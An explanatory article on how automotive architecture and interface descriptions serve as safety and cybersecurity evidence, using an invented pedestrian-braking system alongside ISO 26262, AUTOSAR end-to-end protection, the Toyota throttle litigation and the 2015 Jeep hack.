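# Architecture and interface descriptions as assurance evidence for automotive AI

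## What these descriptions are, and the braking system used as the example

In automotive engineering, an *architecture description* is the controlled record of a system's components, what each does, and how they are connected and layered. An *interface description* records what crosses one of those connections: the data, their units and meaning, their timing and priority, the checks on them, and what the parts at either end do when the data are wrong or stop coming. Engineers write these records mainly so that separate teams, usually in separate companies, can build parts that fit together. People who judge whether a car is safe also use them, including engineers at the authorities that grant *type approval*, the certification, required before sale, that a vehicle type meets regulations. These reviewers look for places where a fault, an attack or a mistaken output could get through, and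 ask what guards each one.

Neural networks have made this second use more important. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can determine that behaviour by reading its code. Much of the argument for its safety therefore depends on the parts around it, especially those between its output and the brakes.

Official definitions come close to the ones above. ISO 26262 is the main standard for *functional safety*, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics. In both its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), and its second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), an architecture lets a reader identify building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces. The 2011 definition also includes the allocation of functions to hardware and software, and the 2018 definition replaces functions with requirements. This change matters to a reviewer, who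 can test a part against a requirement, while a function only describes what the part is for. The security counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, includes components, boundaries, interfaces and interactions in its definition, but not allocation. The safety definition may change again, since the comment period on ISO's working draft of a new vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026.

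A sketch does not count as a controlled description. In ISO 26262, a *baseline* is an approved set of documents or components that serves as the basis for later changes. An architecture description outside a baseline is weak evidence, because a reviewer cannot tell which version of the car it describes.

### How a car's electronics fit together

Sensors measure quantities such as wheel speed or the distance to the car in front. Electronic control units (ECUs), which are small computers, use these measurements to calculate a response. Actuators, such as brake valves, carry out that response. Data buses, which are cables that many units share, carry messages between them. *Chiplets on Wheels* (2024), a review of computing hardware for autonomous vehicles, calls this whole arrangement the *E/E architecture* (for electrical and electronic).

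Cars often contain more than 100 control units. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) attributes this to the industry's old practice of adding a new unit for each new function. Manufacturers then grouped units into domains, such as the powertrain, to bring some order. *Methodical Approach for Centralization Evaluation of Modern Automotive E/E Architectures* (2022) describes a powerful domain controller in each group, with specialised units below it. A slow, cheap bus called LIN serves simple sensors and actuators. Units that exchange a lot of messages use CAN, or its faster variant CAN FD, which carries up to 5 megabits per second. Automotive Ethernet, which is faster still, mostly links one domain to another. A *central gateway* typically sits where the networks meet and can pass or block messages between them.

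The current trend is to group units by where they are in the car. In the zonal layout that *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes, a zone controller serves all the units near it, whatever their function, and connects them to other zones, either directly or through a central vehicle computer. *Chiplets on Wheels* credits this layout with lower complexity and better security. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* notes that units that work together now often sit in different zones and have to exchange more messages. Both may well be right, but this drawback matters more directly to a review. A braking function may no longer have its own cable, and two functions that used to sit in separate boxes may now be programs on one computer, separated only by software.

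A wiring diagram shows none of that, which is one reason automotive engineers describe a system at more than one level. *Agile Beyond Teams and Feedback Beyond Software in Automotive Systems* (2022) names functional, logical and technical levels. The functional level treats the system as a black box and describes only what it does. The logical level splits it into cooperating parts, and the technical level assigns those parts to actual computers and networks. A reviewer needs the functional level to learn what the brakes are supposed to do, and the technical level to learn whether a fault in the music player can disturb them.

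The manufacturer buys many of these parts from suppliers and joins them together. ISO 26262 therefore has a *development interface agreement*, which ISO's 2011 vocabulary defines as an agreement between customer and supplier on who is responsible for which activities, evidence and documents. "Interface" here means the one between the companies. ISO/SAE 21434 has a clause with the same purpose for security work. A supplier may withhold its source code and trained network, in which case the interface description can be most of what the manufacturer's engineers see of the part.

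### A car that brakes for pedestrians

The example is an automatic emergency braking system in an invented car. The system brakes without the driver when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A forward camera and a radar send data to a driving computer, where a neural network detects pedestrians in the camera images, a fusion program combines these detections with the radar's, and a third program decides whether to brake. A brake controller carries out the decision. The rest of the car connects through a central gateway, which serves the telematics unit (the car's mobile-network modem), the diagnostic port where a workshop plugs in its tools, and the infotainment unit with the screen, music and phone connection.

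| Interface | From | To | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Camera | Driving computer | Images |
| I2 | Radar | Driving computer | Distance and relative speed of objects ahead |
| I3 | Driving computer | Brake controller | Braking requests |
| I4 | Central gateway | Driving computer | Messages from the rest of the car, such as settings and software updates |
| I5 | Telematics unit | Central gateway | Data from the mobile network |
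| I6 | Diagnostic port | Central gateway | Commands from workshop tools |
| I7 | Infotainment unit | Central gateway | The driver's settings |
| I8 | Brake controller | Driving computer | Vehicle speed and brake status |

Several of these links carry traffic both ways (a workshop tool is sent replies, for example), but the table lists only the direction in which traffic could influence the braking. A *control path* is the chain of components through which a command reaches the brakes, steering or drive. One control path here runs from the driving computer over I3 to the brake controller, and another starts at the driver's pedal. The links between the three programs inside the driving computer have no number, but they need a description as much as the cables do.

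The closest published system to this one is SMIRK, a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* together with its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When SMIRK's radar detects an object, a program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the program sends the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second trained model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes both checks. At its top speed of 70 km/h, SMIRK is about 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian four seconds before collision, and the required rate of ten images per second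 allows about 40 images in that time.

SMIRK also illustrates two terms from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO's specification for AI in cars. An *AI system* is the trained model together with surrounding parts such as pre-processing and post-processing. Similarly, the component for which Borg and colleagues argue safety contains two trained models and three ordinary programs. The *input space* is the set of road situations and data formats for which the developers specify that an AI system works. SMIRK's is limited to rural single-lane asphalt roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, and to camera images 752 pixels wide and 480 high.

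In SMIRK, a radar detection triggers everything else, so the camera network never processes an object that the radar has missed. The example car has a fusion program instead, and whether it has the same weakness depends on how that program treats a pedestrian detected by only one sensor. SMIRK has no gateway, telematics unit, diagnostic port or infotainment unit, and Borg and colleagues left security out of their scope, so SMIRK is no help with I4 to I7.

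### Hazards and threats

ISO 26262 defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm caused by the system's malfunctioning behaviour, but notes that the term more generally means any potential source of harm. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking. They rated a miss very high in severity but also high in controllability, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking slightly lower in severity and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Tuning the system to brake more readily will reduce misses but increase ghost braking.

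Ratings like these help determine the *ASIL* (Automotive Safety Integrity Level), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous the safety work must be, with D the strictest.

A *threat* involves someone who intends to cause the trouble. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, describe a threat scenario as the potential cause of a compromise. In their illustration, an attacker forges messages to the brake control unit, the car brakes fully at high speed, and another vehicle collides with it. The people in the car would experience this as ghost braking. In the example car, the forged message might enter through the telematics unit and travel over I5 and I4 to the driving computer, which would then send its own request over I3.

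Faults and attacks need different defences, even on the same cable. A *safety control* detects or limits the effect of a fault or a wrong output; ISO 26262 calls this a "safety mechanism". A *security control* prevents, detects or limits a deliberate attack. For example, a checksum on I3 is a number that the sender computes from the message and the receiver computes again. It detects a message garbled by electrical noise, but it does not stop an attacker who can write to the cable, because the attacker can compute the right checksum for a forged message. To stop that, the two ends need a secret key that the attacker lacks. An architecture description that marks I3 as "protected" is therefore of little use unless it states what I3 is protected against.

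A third cause of wrong braking is the network mistaking a traffic cone for a child, even though nothing is broken and no one is attacking the system. ISO 26262 does not cover this case, but ISO 21448 does, and ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both standards for AI. SMIRK's second trained model, which rejects unfamiliar images, is a safety control against such errors and is itself a neural network.

*TARA* (threat analysis and risk assessment) is the counterpart of hazard analysis for attacks, and engineers working to ISO/SAE 21434 derive security requirements from it. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the analysts start with the system's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and a list of security assumptions. They use the architecture to identify what is worth attacking and how an attacker could reach it, so an omission in the architecture drawing carries over into the analysis. If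 I7 is missing, the analysts are unlikely to ask what a malicious phone app could do to the brakes. They focus much of their attention on each *trust boundary*, a point where data or commands pass between parts that operate under different security assumptions. I5 is one, because the telematics unit connects to the public mobile network and the gateway connects to the rest of the car.

### Placement and effectiveness

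Suppose the interface description for I3 states that the brake controller discards any request with a wrong checksum. A reviewer learns from this that the design contains a control and that it is in the brake controller. That is the right place for it, because a check in the driving computer would miss anything that happens to the message on the way. The reviewer also learns that the control depends on both ends computing the checksum the same way, which is worth asking about if two suppliers wrote the two programs.

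A drawing can show where a control sits in a system, but not whether it works. ISO's 2018 vocabulary gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and goes into a safe state. If a common cause makes both sensors wrong in the same direction, and the difference stays under 5 °C, the comparison doesn't detect the fault, even though it is correctly placed on the drawing. A more detailed drawing might show that both sensors share a power supply, which would give the reviewer a reason to ask for a test, but it could not show the result. For hardware controls, ISO 26262 uses a figure called *diagnostic coverage*, which is the share of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Engineers get that figure by analysing and testing the hardware, not from a drawing.

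The evidence for SMIRK divides in the same way. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, which requires 34 items. Three are descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the machine-learning component. Five are sets of results, including those from tests of the network on images it had not been trained on and from tests of the whole system in the simulator. Most of the others are requirements, data, logs and arguments.

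The two kinds of evidence are tied together by *control linkage*, the traceable chain from a hazard or threat to a requirement, to the control and its place in the architecture, and to the test that shows the control works. This is a working term; standards bodies write "traceability", and a catalogue summary of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* lists required work products for that purpose. One chain in SMIRK runs from ghost braking to a requirement that the component reject input unlike its training data, then to the second trained model and its tests. For AI in production cars, the chain starts in other people's documents, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle.

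*Integration review* is also a working term. It means checking, when parts are joined, whether the description is complete, consistent and true of what was built. No standard gives the whole activity one name. ISO 26262 had a clause on "item integration and testing" in 2011, and it also has the *confirmation review*, an independent check of a single document. In 2011 the reviewer checked whether the document met the standard's requirements. Since 2018 the reviewer has had to judge whether it gives "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to safety, which requires more judgement. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on "AI system integration and verification", and ISO/SAE 21434 has one on validating security at the vehicle level.

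The phrase "true of what was built" refers to the *as-built system*, the hardware, software and configuration actually in the vehicle. This system can stop matching the documents even if nobody changes the code, because engineers load calibration values, such as the limits and thresholds the software uses, after building the software. Cables can also differ from the drawing. According to the table above, the gateway has no direct link to the brake controller, so a forged message from outside has to get past the driving computer first. If the factory fitted such a link, perhaps so that workshop tools could reach the brakes, that conclusion is wrong and the table will not show the error.

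## Functional safety, from 2011: showing that faults are contained

Engineers working to either edition of ISO 26262 use the architecture description to argue that when one part of the car fails, another part detects the failure or limits its effect before anyone gets hurt.

ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. A 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as configuration management, is due to start on 14 October 2026. Part 4, which covers system architecture, is at an earlier stage, and the comment period on its second working draft closed in March 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put publication in 2027 at the earliest, so the 2018 edition still applies.

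### From a safety goal to a chip

Work under ISO 26262 starts from a *safety goal*, a top-level requirement that answers one hazard. For ghost braking in the example car, the goal might be that the car shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent. Engineers derive *functional safety requirements* from the goal and assign each one to a block in an early sketch of the architecture. One such requirement might be that the brakes shall release if the driving computer fails. *ATRIUM* (2020), a paper on designing such architectures under uncertainty, warns that an error or gap in the sketch leads to expensive rework of the safety concept. According to *AD-EYE* (2019), ISO 26262 does not specify the sketch's form and assumes that engineers obtain it from elsewhere. A reviewer may therefore receive a detailed model or only a simple block diagram.

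During system development the engineers turn these into *technical safety requirements*, with values and deadlines. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the two records the engineers produce. The system design specification contains the hardware and software architecture, all the interfaces and the non-safety requirements. The *technical safety concept* maps every technical safety requirement to the hardware or software component that has to meet it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018) covers both in one clause and calls the former the "system architectural design". The engineers have to define the internal and external interfaces of safety-related parts so that other parts cannot disturb the safety-related ones. They also have to specify the safety mechanisms, including how each one brings the car to a safe state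 and how quickly.

One more record covers the boundary inside each control unit between programs and the chip they run on. Texas Instruments (2026) describes the *hardware-software interface* as the set of safety-critical connections across that boundary, and says engineers introduce this interface in the technical safety concept. Different people usually design the two sides, and *A Versatile Approach for an ISO26262 Compliant Hardware-Software Interface Definition* (2015) calls the record especially important because it joins different technologies. ISO 26262 requires the following content. The examples are invented and concern the brake controller.

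| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating modes of the hardware and their settings | The network adapter's normal, sleep and test modes, and its data rate |
| Hardware features that keep elements independent or separate programs | A memory protection unit that blocks writes outside a program's own area |
| Which hardware resources programs share and which they have to themselves | One timer reserved for braking; main memory shared |
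| How software gains access to each device | Software requests each pressure reading over a serial link |
| Timing constraints | Software must reset the watchdog timer every 10 ms |
| Diagnostic functions in hardware, and those that software performs on hardware | The chip reports low supply voltage; software tests the memory at start-up |

A detail missing from this record can leave a control disabled even though it looks fine on the larger drawing. For example, if the record omits that the watchdog timer stops in test mode, nobody may think to check that the chip has left test mode before the car drives off.

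### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Developing software to ASIL D is expensive, and ISO 26262 lets engineers reduce the burden through *ASIL decomposition*. As *AD-EYE* explains it, they duplicate a requirement and allocate the copies to "sufficiently independent" elements, each with a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or an ASIL C and an ASIL A. Engineers write the halves as B(D), so that the original grade stays visible. Suppose they have graded ghost braking ASIL D in the example car. They could proceed like this:

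1. They state the requirement: no request for hard braking shall go out over I3 unless an object ahead is on a collision course.
2. They allocate it, at ASIL B(D), to the existing chain of detection, fusion and decision programs. (The chain contains a neural network, which raises further problems for ISO 26262.)
3. They add a small monitor program that reads the radar data and blocks any request when the radar reports no such object. It receives the same requirement, also at ASIL B(D).
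4. They show that each element would meet the requirement by itself if the other failed.
5. They show that no single cause can defeat both.

The saving is limited because the targets for random hardware failures remain those of ASIL D, and engineers must still integrate the two elements to ASIL D.

Step 5 requires a *dependent failure analysis*. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, defines failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose each element wrongly lets a request through once in 10,000 opportunities. If the two are independent, both do so once in 100 million. If one in a hundred of these failures has a cause that affects both, that rises to about once in a million, a hundred times as often. Engineers do not normally assign such probabilities to software faults, but even a small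 shared cause can greatly reduce the benefit of a second element.

The analysts therefore list everything the two elements share. Here both run on the driving computer, so they share its processor, clock and power supply. They also share I2. If the radar reports an obstacle that does not exist, the report immediately satisfies the monitor, and it also satisfies the main chain if the fusion program can brake on radar data alone. One radar fault would then defeat both elements, and the engineers could not justify the lower grade.

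They could make the fusion program wait for the camera to confirm the obstacle, or hold the radar itself to ASIL D. They could also move the monitor to the brake controller, which solves the shared-processor problem but requires a radar link that is missing from the interface table. Each of these options would change the architecture description, so a reviewer should check that the dependent failure analysis refers to the current version. The monitor also blocks braking for a pedestrian whom the camera detects but the radar misses.

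### Programs that share a computer

*Freedom from interference* means that a failure in one element does not spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. It is a weaker property than independence, which also rules out common causes. It matters most when programs of different grades run on one computer. For example, if the driving computer also draws the parking camera's picture for the driver, the program that draws it probably has no ASIL. According to the summary of ISO 26262 in *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (AUTOSAR, 2023), engineers can then either develop all the software to the highest grade present or show that the lower-graded programs do not interfere with the higher-graded ones. AUTOSAR is a consortium of car makers and suppliers that publishes specifications for the software in control units, which vendors then implement. Its overview follows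 ISO 26262's grouping of the ways one program can disturb another.

A faulty program may write into *memory* that belongs to another. The usual defence is partitioning, in which the hardware and operating system confine each group of programs to its own area. According to AUTOSAR, partitioning does not apply to programs that designers have marked as trusted, may not separate tasks within one group, and is not provided for within the basic software that all the programs rely on. If an architecture description only labels the driving computer "memory partitioning", a reader cannot tell whether the parking-picture program is trusted and so exempt.

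A program may also take too much *time* or get stuck, so that the braking programs run late. The operating system can enforce a time budget for each task. A watchdog can check that programs reach checkpoints in their code often enough, in the right order and within set times. AUTOSAR acknowledges that these checks can miss faults. The check on the time between two checkpoints runs only when the program reaches the later one, so a program that never gets there goes unnoticed unless another check covers it. A single checkpoint at the start of a program shows that it starts regularly, but not that it finishes. Reviewers therefore need the checkpoints' positions and limits.

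The remaining group is *exchange of information*, which covers messages that arrive corrupted, late, twice, in the wrong order, at the wrong receiver or not at all. AUTOSAR also supplies defences for this group, but its *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) cautions that engineers can still build unsafe systems with AUTOSAR mechanisms, and AUTOSAR assigns no ASIL to any part of its architecture. A reviewer who sees "AUTOSAR-compliant" on a drawing knows which defences were available to the engineers, but needs the configuration to find out whether they switched them on and with what settings.

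### Protecting a message from end to end

On I3, the sending software adds control data to each braking request, and the receiving software checks that data. This is called *end-to-end protection*. It appeals to architects because the cable, the network chips and any gateway in between need no safety grade of their own, since AUTOSAR's *Requirements on E2E* (2020) is meant to allow safe transmission over a path that is not safety-related. The table shows the checks in AUTOSAR's Profile 1, a standard combination for short messages.

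| Check | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | The sender increases a 4-bit number with every message; the receiver checks that it has moved on correctly | The number repeats after at most 16 messages, so losing exactly one full round looks normal to this check |
| Checksum | The sender computes an 8-bit value from the data, and the receiver computes it again | There are only 256 values, so a thoroughly scrambled message has roughly a 1 in 256 chance of matching |
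| Data ID | Both ends include a 16-bit identifier for the message in the checksum without sending it, so a misdelivered message should fail | Different identifiers can produce the same 8-bit checksum |
| Timeout | The receiver notices when the counter stops advancing | A constant delay, since the counter still advances on schedule |

The checks partly make up for each other's gaps. Losing 16 messages in a row would bring the counter back to the value the receiver expects, but at one message every 20 ms that would take 320 ms, and the timeout would detect the loss long before then. For longer data, AUTOSAR offers Profile 4, which has a 32-bit checksum. Stopping an attacker requires message authentication, which neither these checks nor the plain checksum on I3 provides.

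How much of this is enough depends on the car. AUTOSAR's protocol specification of 2024 leaves it to the user to demonstrate that a profile detects enough errors, given the error rate of the line, the number of units on the network, how often messages repeat and whether a gateway sits on the path. Several of these facts come from the architecture description, and a later change to the network can invalidate the demonstration even if the braking software stays the same. *On the Fault Detection Capabilities of AUTOSAR's End-to-End Communication Protection CRC's* (2011) found little in an early version of the specification about how many faults the profiles catch.

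The protection also depends on messages being sent regularly. If the driving computer sent a message only to request braking, the brake controller could not tell a lost request from no request. The driving computer in the example therefore sends a message every 20 ms, whether or not it is requesting braking. Engineers call such a regular message a *heartbeat*.

### A timing budget for I3

Suppose the driving computer requests hard braking and then freezes. The brake controller keeps acting on that request while the car behind gets closer. AUTOSAR defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the longest time a fault can be active before a hazard occurs. The system must detect the fault and react to it, here by releasing the brakes, within that interval. The numbers below are illustrative.

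The interval is 200 ms. The brake controller treats the driving computer as failed after three missed heartbeats, then takes 40 ms to release the brakes. In the worst case, the computer freezes just after sending a heartbeat, so the third miss comes 3 × 20 = 60 ms later. Detection and reaction take 60 + 40 = 100 ms, which leaves a margin of 100 ms.

Now suppose the interface description still shows I3 as a direct cable, but the car's network designers have routed it through a zone controller whose queue holds six messages. At 20 ms each, every message reaches the brake controller 120 ms late.

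| Time after the driving computer freezes | As described | With the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Last heartbeat arrives | 0 ms | 120 ms |
| Third heartbeat missed | 60 ms | 180 ms |
| Brakes released | 100 ms | 220 ms |
| Fault tolerant time interval | 200 ms | 200 ms |

The claim is now false by 20 ms, although every component meets its own specification. The message checks will not reveal the queue, because the heartbeats arrive in order, 20 ms apart, with correct counters and checksums. A timestamp in each message would expose the delay if the two clocks agree. Braking would also start 120 ms late when a real pedestrian steps out. At 70 km/h, the car travels a little over two metres in that time, which test drivers could easily attribute to ordinary variation.

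Smaller omissions also reduce the margin. The 60 ms figure is correct only if the brake controller notices a missing message as soon as it is due. If the controller checks on its own 20 ms cycle, detection can take up to 20 ms longer. Engineers often add a filter so that a brief glitch does not trigger a warning, and the filter's delay belongs in the budget.

The budget is hard to establish on some software platforms. *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (Haraldsson, Basu and colleagues, 2026) examines AUTOSAR's newer platform for powerful computers such as the one in the example. It cites earlier research which found that the platform's specification does not define the order in which a program processes incoming messages, and that nobody can guarantee how long a message takes to arrive. AUTOSAR had specified a way to make programs run more predictably,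 but removed those requirements in later releases. If the driving computer runs this platform, the interface description for I3 needs a measured or enforced upper limit on delay and a note of how the engineers obtained it.

### Testing the parts together

Part 4 of ISO 26262 covers integration and testing at three levels: hardware with software, the complete system, and the vehicle. Three kinds of test are especially useful for checking the descriptions. An *interface test* tries a connection with values across its full permitted range and just beyond it. *Fault injection* deliberately causes a fault to see whether the safety mechanism responds. A *back-to-back test* feeds the same inputs to the design model and the finished software and compares their outputs.

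At the hardware-software level, testers run the brake controller's program on its actual chip. They might flip a bit in memory or stall a task to see whether the watchdog restarts the unit. A back-to-back test at this level can reveal rounding differences between the model and the chip. Traditionally, this stage could not start until the chip was made. *Hardware/Software Co-Simulation of SPI Enabled ASICs and Software Drivers for Fault Injection* notes that if testers then find a fault that software cannot work around, the maker has to fabricate the chip again. It proposes simulating the hardware and software together so that engineers can inject faults earlier.

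At the system level, testers connect the driving computer to the brake controller and run an interface test to check whether both suppliers interpret a request of "5" the same way. One may have meant metres per second squared and the other a percentage of full braking. At the vehicle level, they test the complete car, with its real wiring, voltage dips when the engine starts and perhaps a workshop tool sending commands through I6.

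Where testers inject a fault can decide the result. In the car with the hidden queue, a tester who unplugs I3 at the brake controller measures 100 ms and records a pass, because the break is downstream of the queue, while one who freezes the driving computer measures 220 ms. Testers choose injection points from the architecture description, so a part missing from the description tends to be missing from the test plan too. It helps to include some tests that treat the whole path as unknown and measure timing only at its two ends.

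### Toyota's electronic throttle

Outsiders seldom get to examine a manufacturer's claim that one part will catch another's failure. In Toyota's case two groups did, and they gave very different accounts. In an electronic throttle, sensors send the accelerator pedal's position to a computer, which opens the throttle; no cable connects the pedal to the engine. After complaints rose about Toyotas accelerating unintentionally, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to examine the throttle system.

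WardsAuto reported that NASA's engineers could study Toyota's circuit-board layouts and 280,000 lines of software code, and that the two agencies bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation to try to provoke the fault. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) sorted possible causes into nine areas, including the throttle, the pedal and cruise control, and assessed them one by one. It broke the system down by function and did not always go down to individual parts.

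In the U.S. Department of Transportation's February 2011 announcement, the lead engineer, Michael Kirsch, said that NASA "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". The regulator attributed dangerous incidents to sticking or trapped pedals. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quoted the transport secretary as declaring that there was "no electronic-based cause". This overstated the finding, since NASA's own report cautioned that a failure to find proof did not clear the system. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

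The other examination came through a lawsuit, *Bookout v. Toyota*, over the 2007 crash of Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry in Oklahoma, which injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied the source code at length. He testified that a single task in the engine computer both calculated the throttle opening and ran several of the fail-safe checks meant to catch errors in it. If corrupted memory stopped that task, the throttle could stay open while many of the checks stopped too, and the watchdog would not reliably detect the failure. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about single points of failure in the hardware, such as the one converter that handled the signals from both of the pedal's position sensors.

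Toyota argued that the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In October 2013 the jury found against the company and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

The plaintiffs' experts, Barr and Koopman, made a strong case that the design lacked the independence its fail-safes depended on, and I think they had the better of the argument about the architecture. They did not prove that a software fault opened the throttle in Bookout's car, because the kind of fault Barr described could leave no trace, and the jury did not need that degree of proof. NASA had looked for an electronic cause and found none, but the design could still have had weak points. I think the cause of the crash remains open. Toyota designed the car years before ISO 26262 existed, so the trial did not test that standard.

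Barr testified that NASA's analysis had assumed the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, and that the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. The software's safety depends on this hardware property, so it belongs in a hardware-software interface specification. Anyone who compared that record with the actual chip could have caught the error.

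## Vehicle cybersecurity, from 2015: marking trust boundaries and their checks

The safeguards against faults are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat them. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. They disabled its transmission, and at low speed they could also disable the brakes.

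The researchers entered through the infotainment unit, which had its own cellular connection. The unit's main processor ran the screen and the network software but could not send messages on the car's CAN buses. A smaller chip in the same unit could, and it accepted new software without checking who had written it. Once the researchers had replaced this software, the chip sent messages that the transmission and brake controllers accepted as genuine. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States within days.

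*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) cites the attack as a demonstration that a remote attacker can control almost any function of a car that lacks countermeasures. This slightly overstates the result, since several of the effects worked only at low speed. For a reviewer, the more useful lesson is that an accurate diagram can leave out what separates two connections. A diagram could have correctly shown the infotainment unit as one box, with a line to the mobile network and another to the buses, without showing that only the software on the smaller chip kept the two apart and that nothing protected that software.

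Attackers with physical access to the hardware have more options. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists a 2025 laboratory attack on the computer of a connected electric car. Researchers compromised three of its subsystems, two by briefly disturbing their voltage and one by applying an electromagnetic pulse. The owner of such a car has the same access to the computer as the researchers had, and so does anyone who buys one from a scrapyard.

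### From a guidebook to ISO/SAE 21434

SAE International, an engineering society, published the automotive cybersecurity guidebook J3061 in 2016, and ISO/SAE 21434 replaced it in 2021. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022), J3061 and the research projects before it concentrated on single vehicles or sensitive components and often neglected the route an attacker would take between them. ISO/SAE 21434 requires analysts to trace that route, which it calls the *attack path*. This matters because an attack can depend on how the parts are connected, as the Jeep attack did.

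Work under the standard starts with the *item*, a component or group of components that implements one function of the vehicle. The TARA starts from the engineers' description of the item, including its boundary, preliminary architecture and assumptions. The standard's example is a headlamp system. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes a body control unit that sends lamp requests to a power switch, and a camera unit that reports oncoming cars so that the system can dip the beam. A gateway connects this system to a navigation unit and to the diagnostic connector. The Bluetooth, mobile-network and diagnostic interfaces lie outside the item boundary, and an attack could start at any of them.

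An item boundary marks what the analysts are responsible for, which is not the same as a trust boundary. A reviewer who checks only the interfaces inside the headlamp item will miss every place where an attacker could get in.

The next activity is the TARA. The table applies its steps to braking requests on I3 in the example car.

| Step | What the analysts record |
|---|---|
| Asset and property | The braking request, and its integrity, meaning that nobody has forged or altered it |
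| Damage scenario | The car brakes fully on a motorway and the car behind hits it |
| Impact | Severe for safety; financial, operational and privacy effects have their own ratings |
| Threat scenario | Someone forges a braking request |
| Attack path | Mobile network, telematics unit, I5, gateway, I4, driving computer, I3 |
| Feasibility | A rating from very low to high |
| Risk value | A number from 1 to 5 that combines impact and feasibility |
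| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk |

If the analysts decide to reduce the risk, they write a *cybersecurity goal*, such as "nobody outside the car shall be able to cause braking". Engineers then choose controls, derive requirements from the goal and allocate them to parts of the item or to its surroundings. If the analysts retain or share the risk, they record a *cybersecurity claim* with their reasons. For the Jeep, such a claim could have been "the infotainment unit cannot send messages on the buses", and a reviewer would have wanted to know who had tested it.

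As they integrate the parts, engineers verify that each one meets its security specification. They then validate the whole vehicle in its intended series-production configuration, and must confirm that the cybersecurity goals hold and no unreasonable risk remains. A test on a prototype with different settings is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that apply to the as-built system in functional safety.

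### How easy is the attack?

ISO/SAE 21434 lets the organisation choose how to rate attack feasibility and gives three example methods in an annex. Breier and Hou found that two of these rate the feasibility of every attack needing physical access as very low, however well the part is protected. The third adds points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the item, access and equipment an attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

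The example attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that a control unit makes on its own software at start-up or during an update. The points for time and expertise are based on published attacks on components without special protection. Knowledge scores zero throughout because the attacker needs no confidential information.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Access | Total | Feasibility |
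|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to work out the attack, with a unit of their own | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Someone repeating a published attack on their own car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Someone repeating it in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| A stranger repeating it on someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The chip is the same in every row. If the impact is severe, the standard's example matrix gives a risk value of 2 for the attacker in the top row and 5 for the owner repeating a published attack. Breier and Hou recommend basing the rating on the person who repeats a known attack, because cars stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread. Their argument is persuasive, but they estimated the point values themselves and have not measured whether different analysts would agree on them. A reviewer should at least expect the analysts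 to state in the TARA which attackers they had in mind.

### Drawing the boundaries and applying STRIDE

Analysts usually mark trust boundaries on a *data flow diagram*, which shows the parts that process or store data, the outside parties that send or receive it, and an arrow for each flow. They draw each trust boundary as a line across the arrows. Ebrahimi and colleagues use a version adapted to vehicles, in which the parts include sensors and control units, each connection has a type such as CAN or Bluetooth, and marks identify the assets. A part can contain its own diagram. Such a diagram could have shown the Jeep's two chips as separate parts with a boundary between them.

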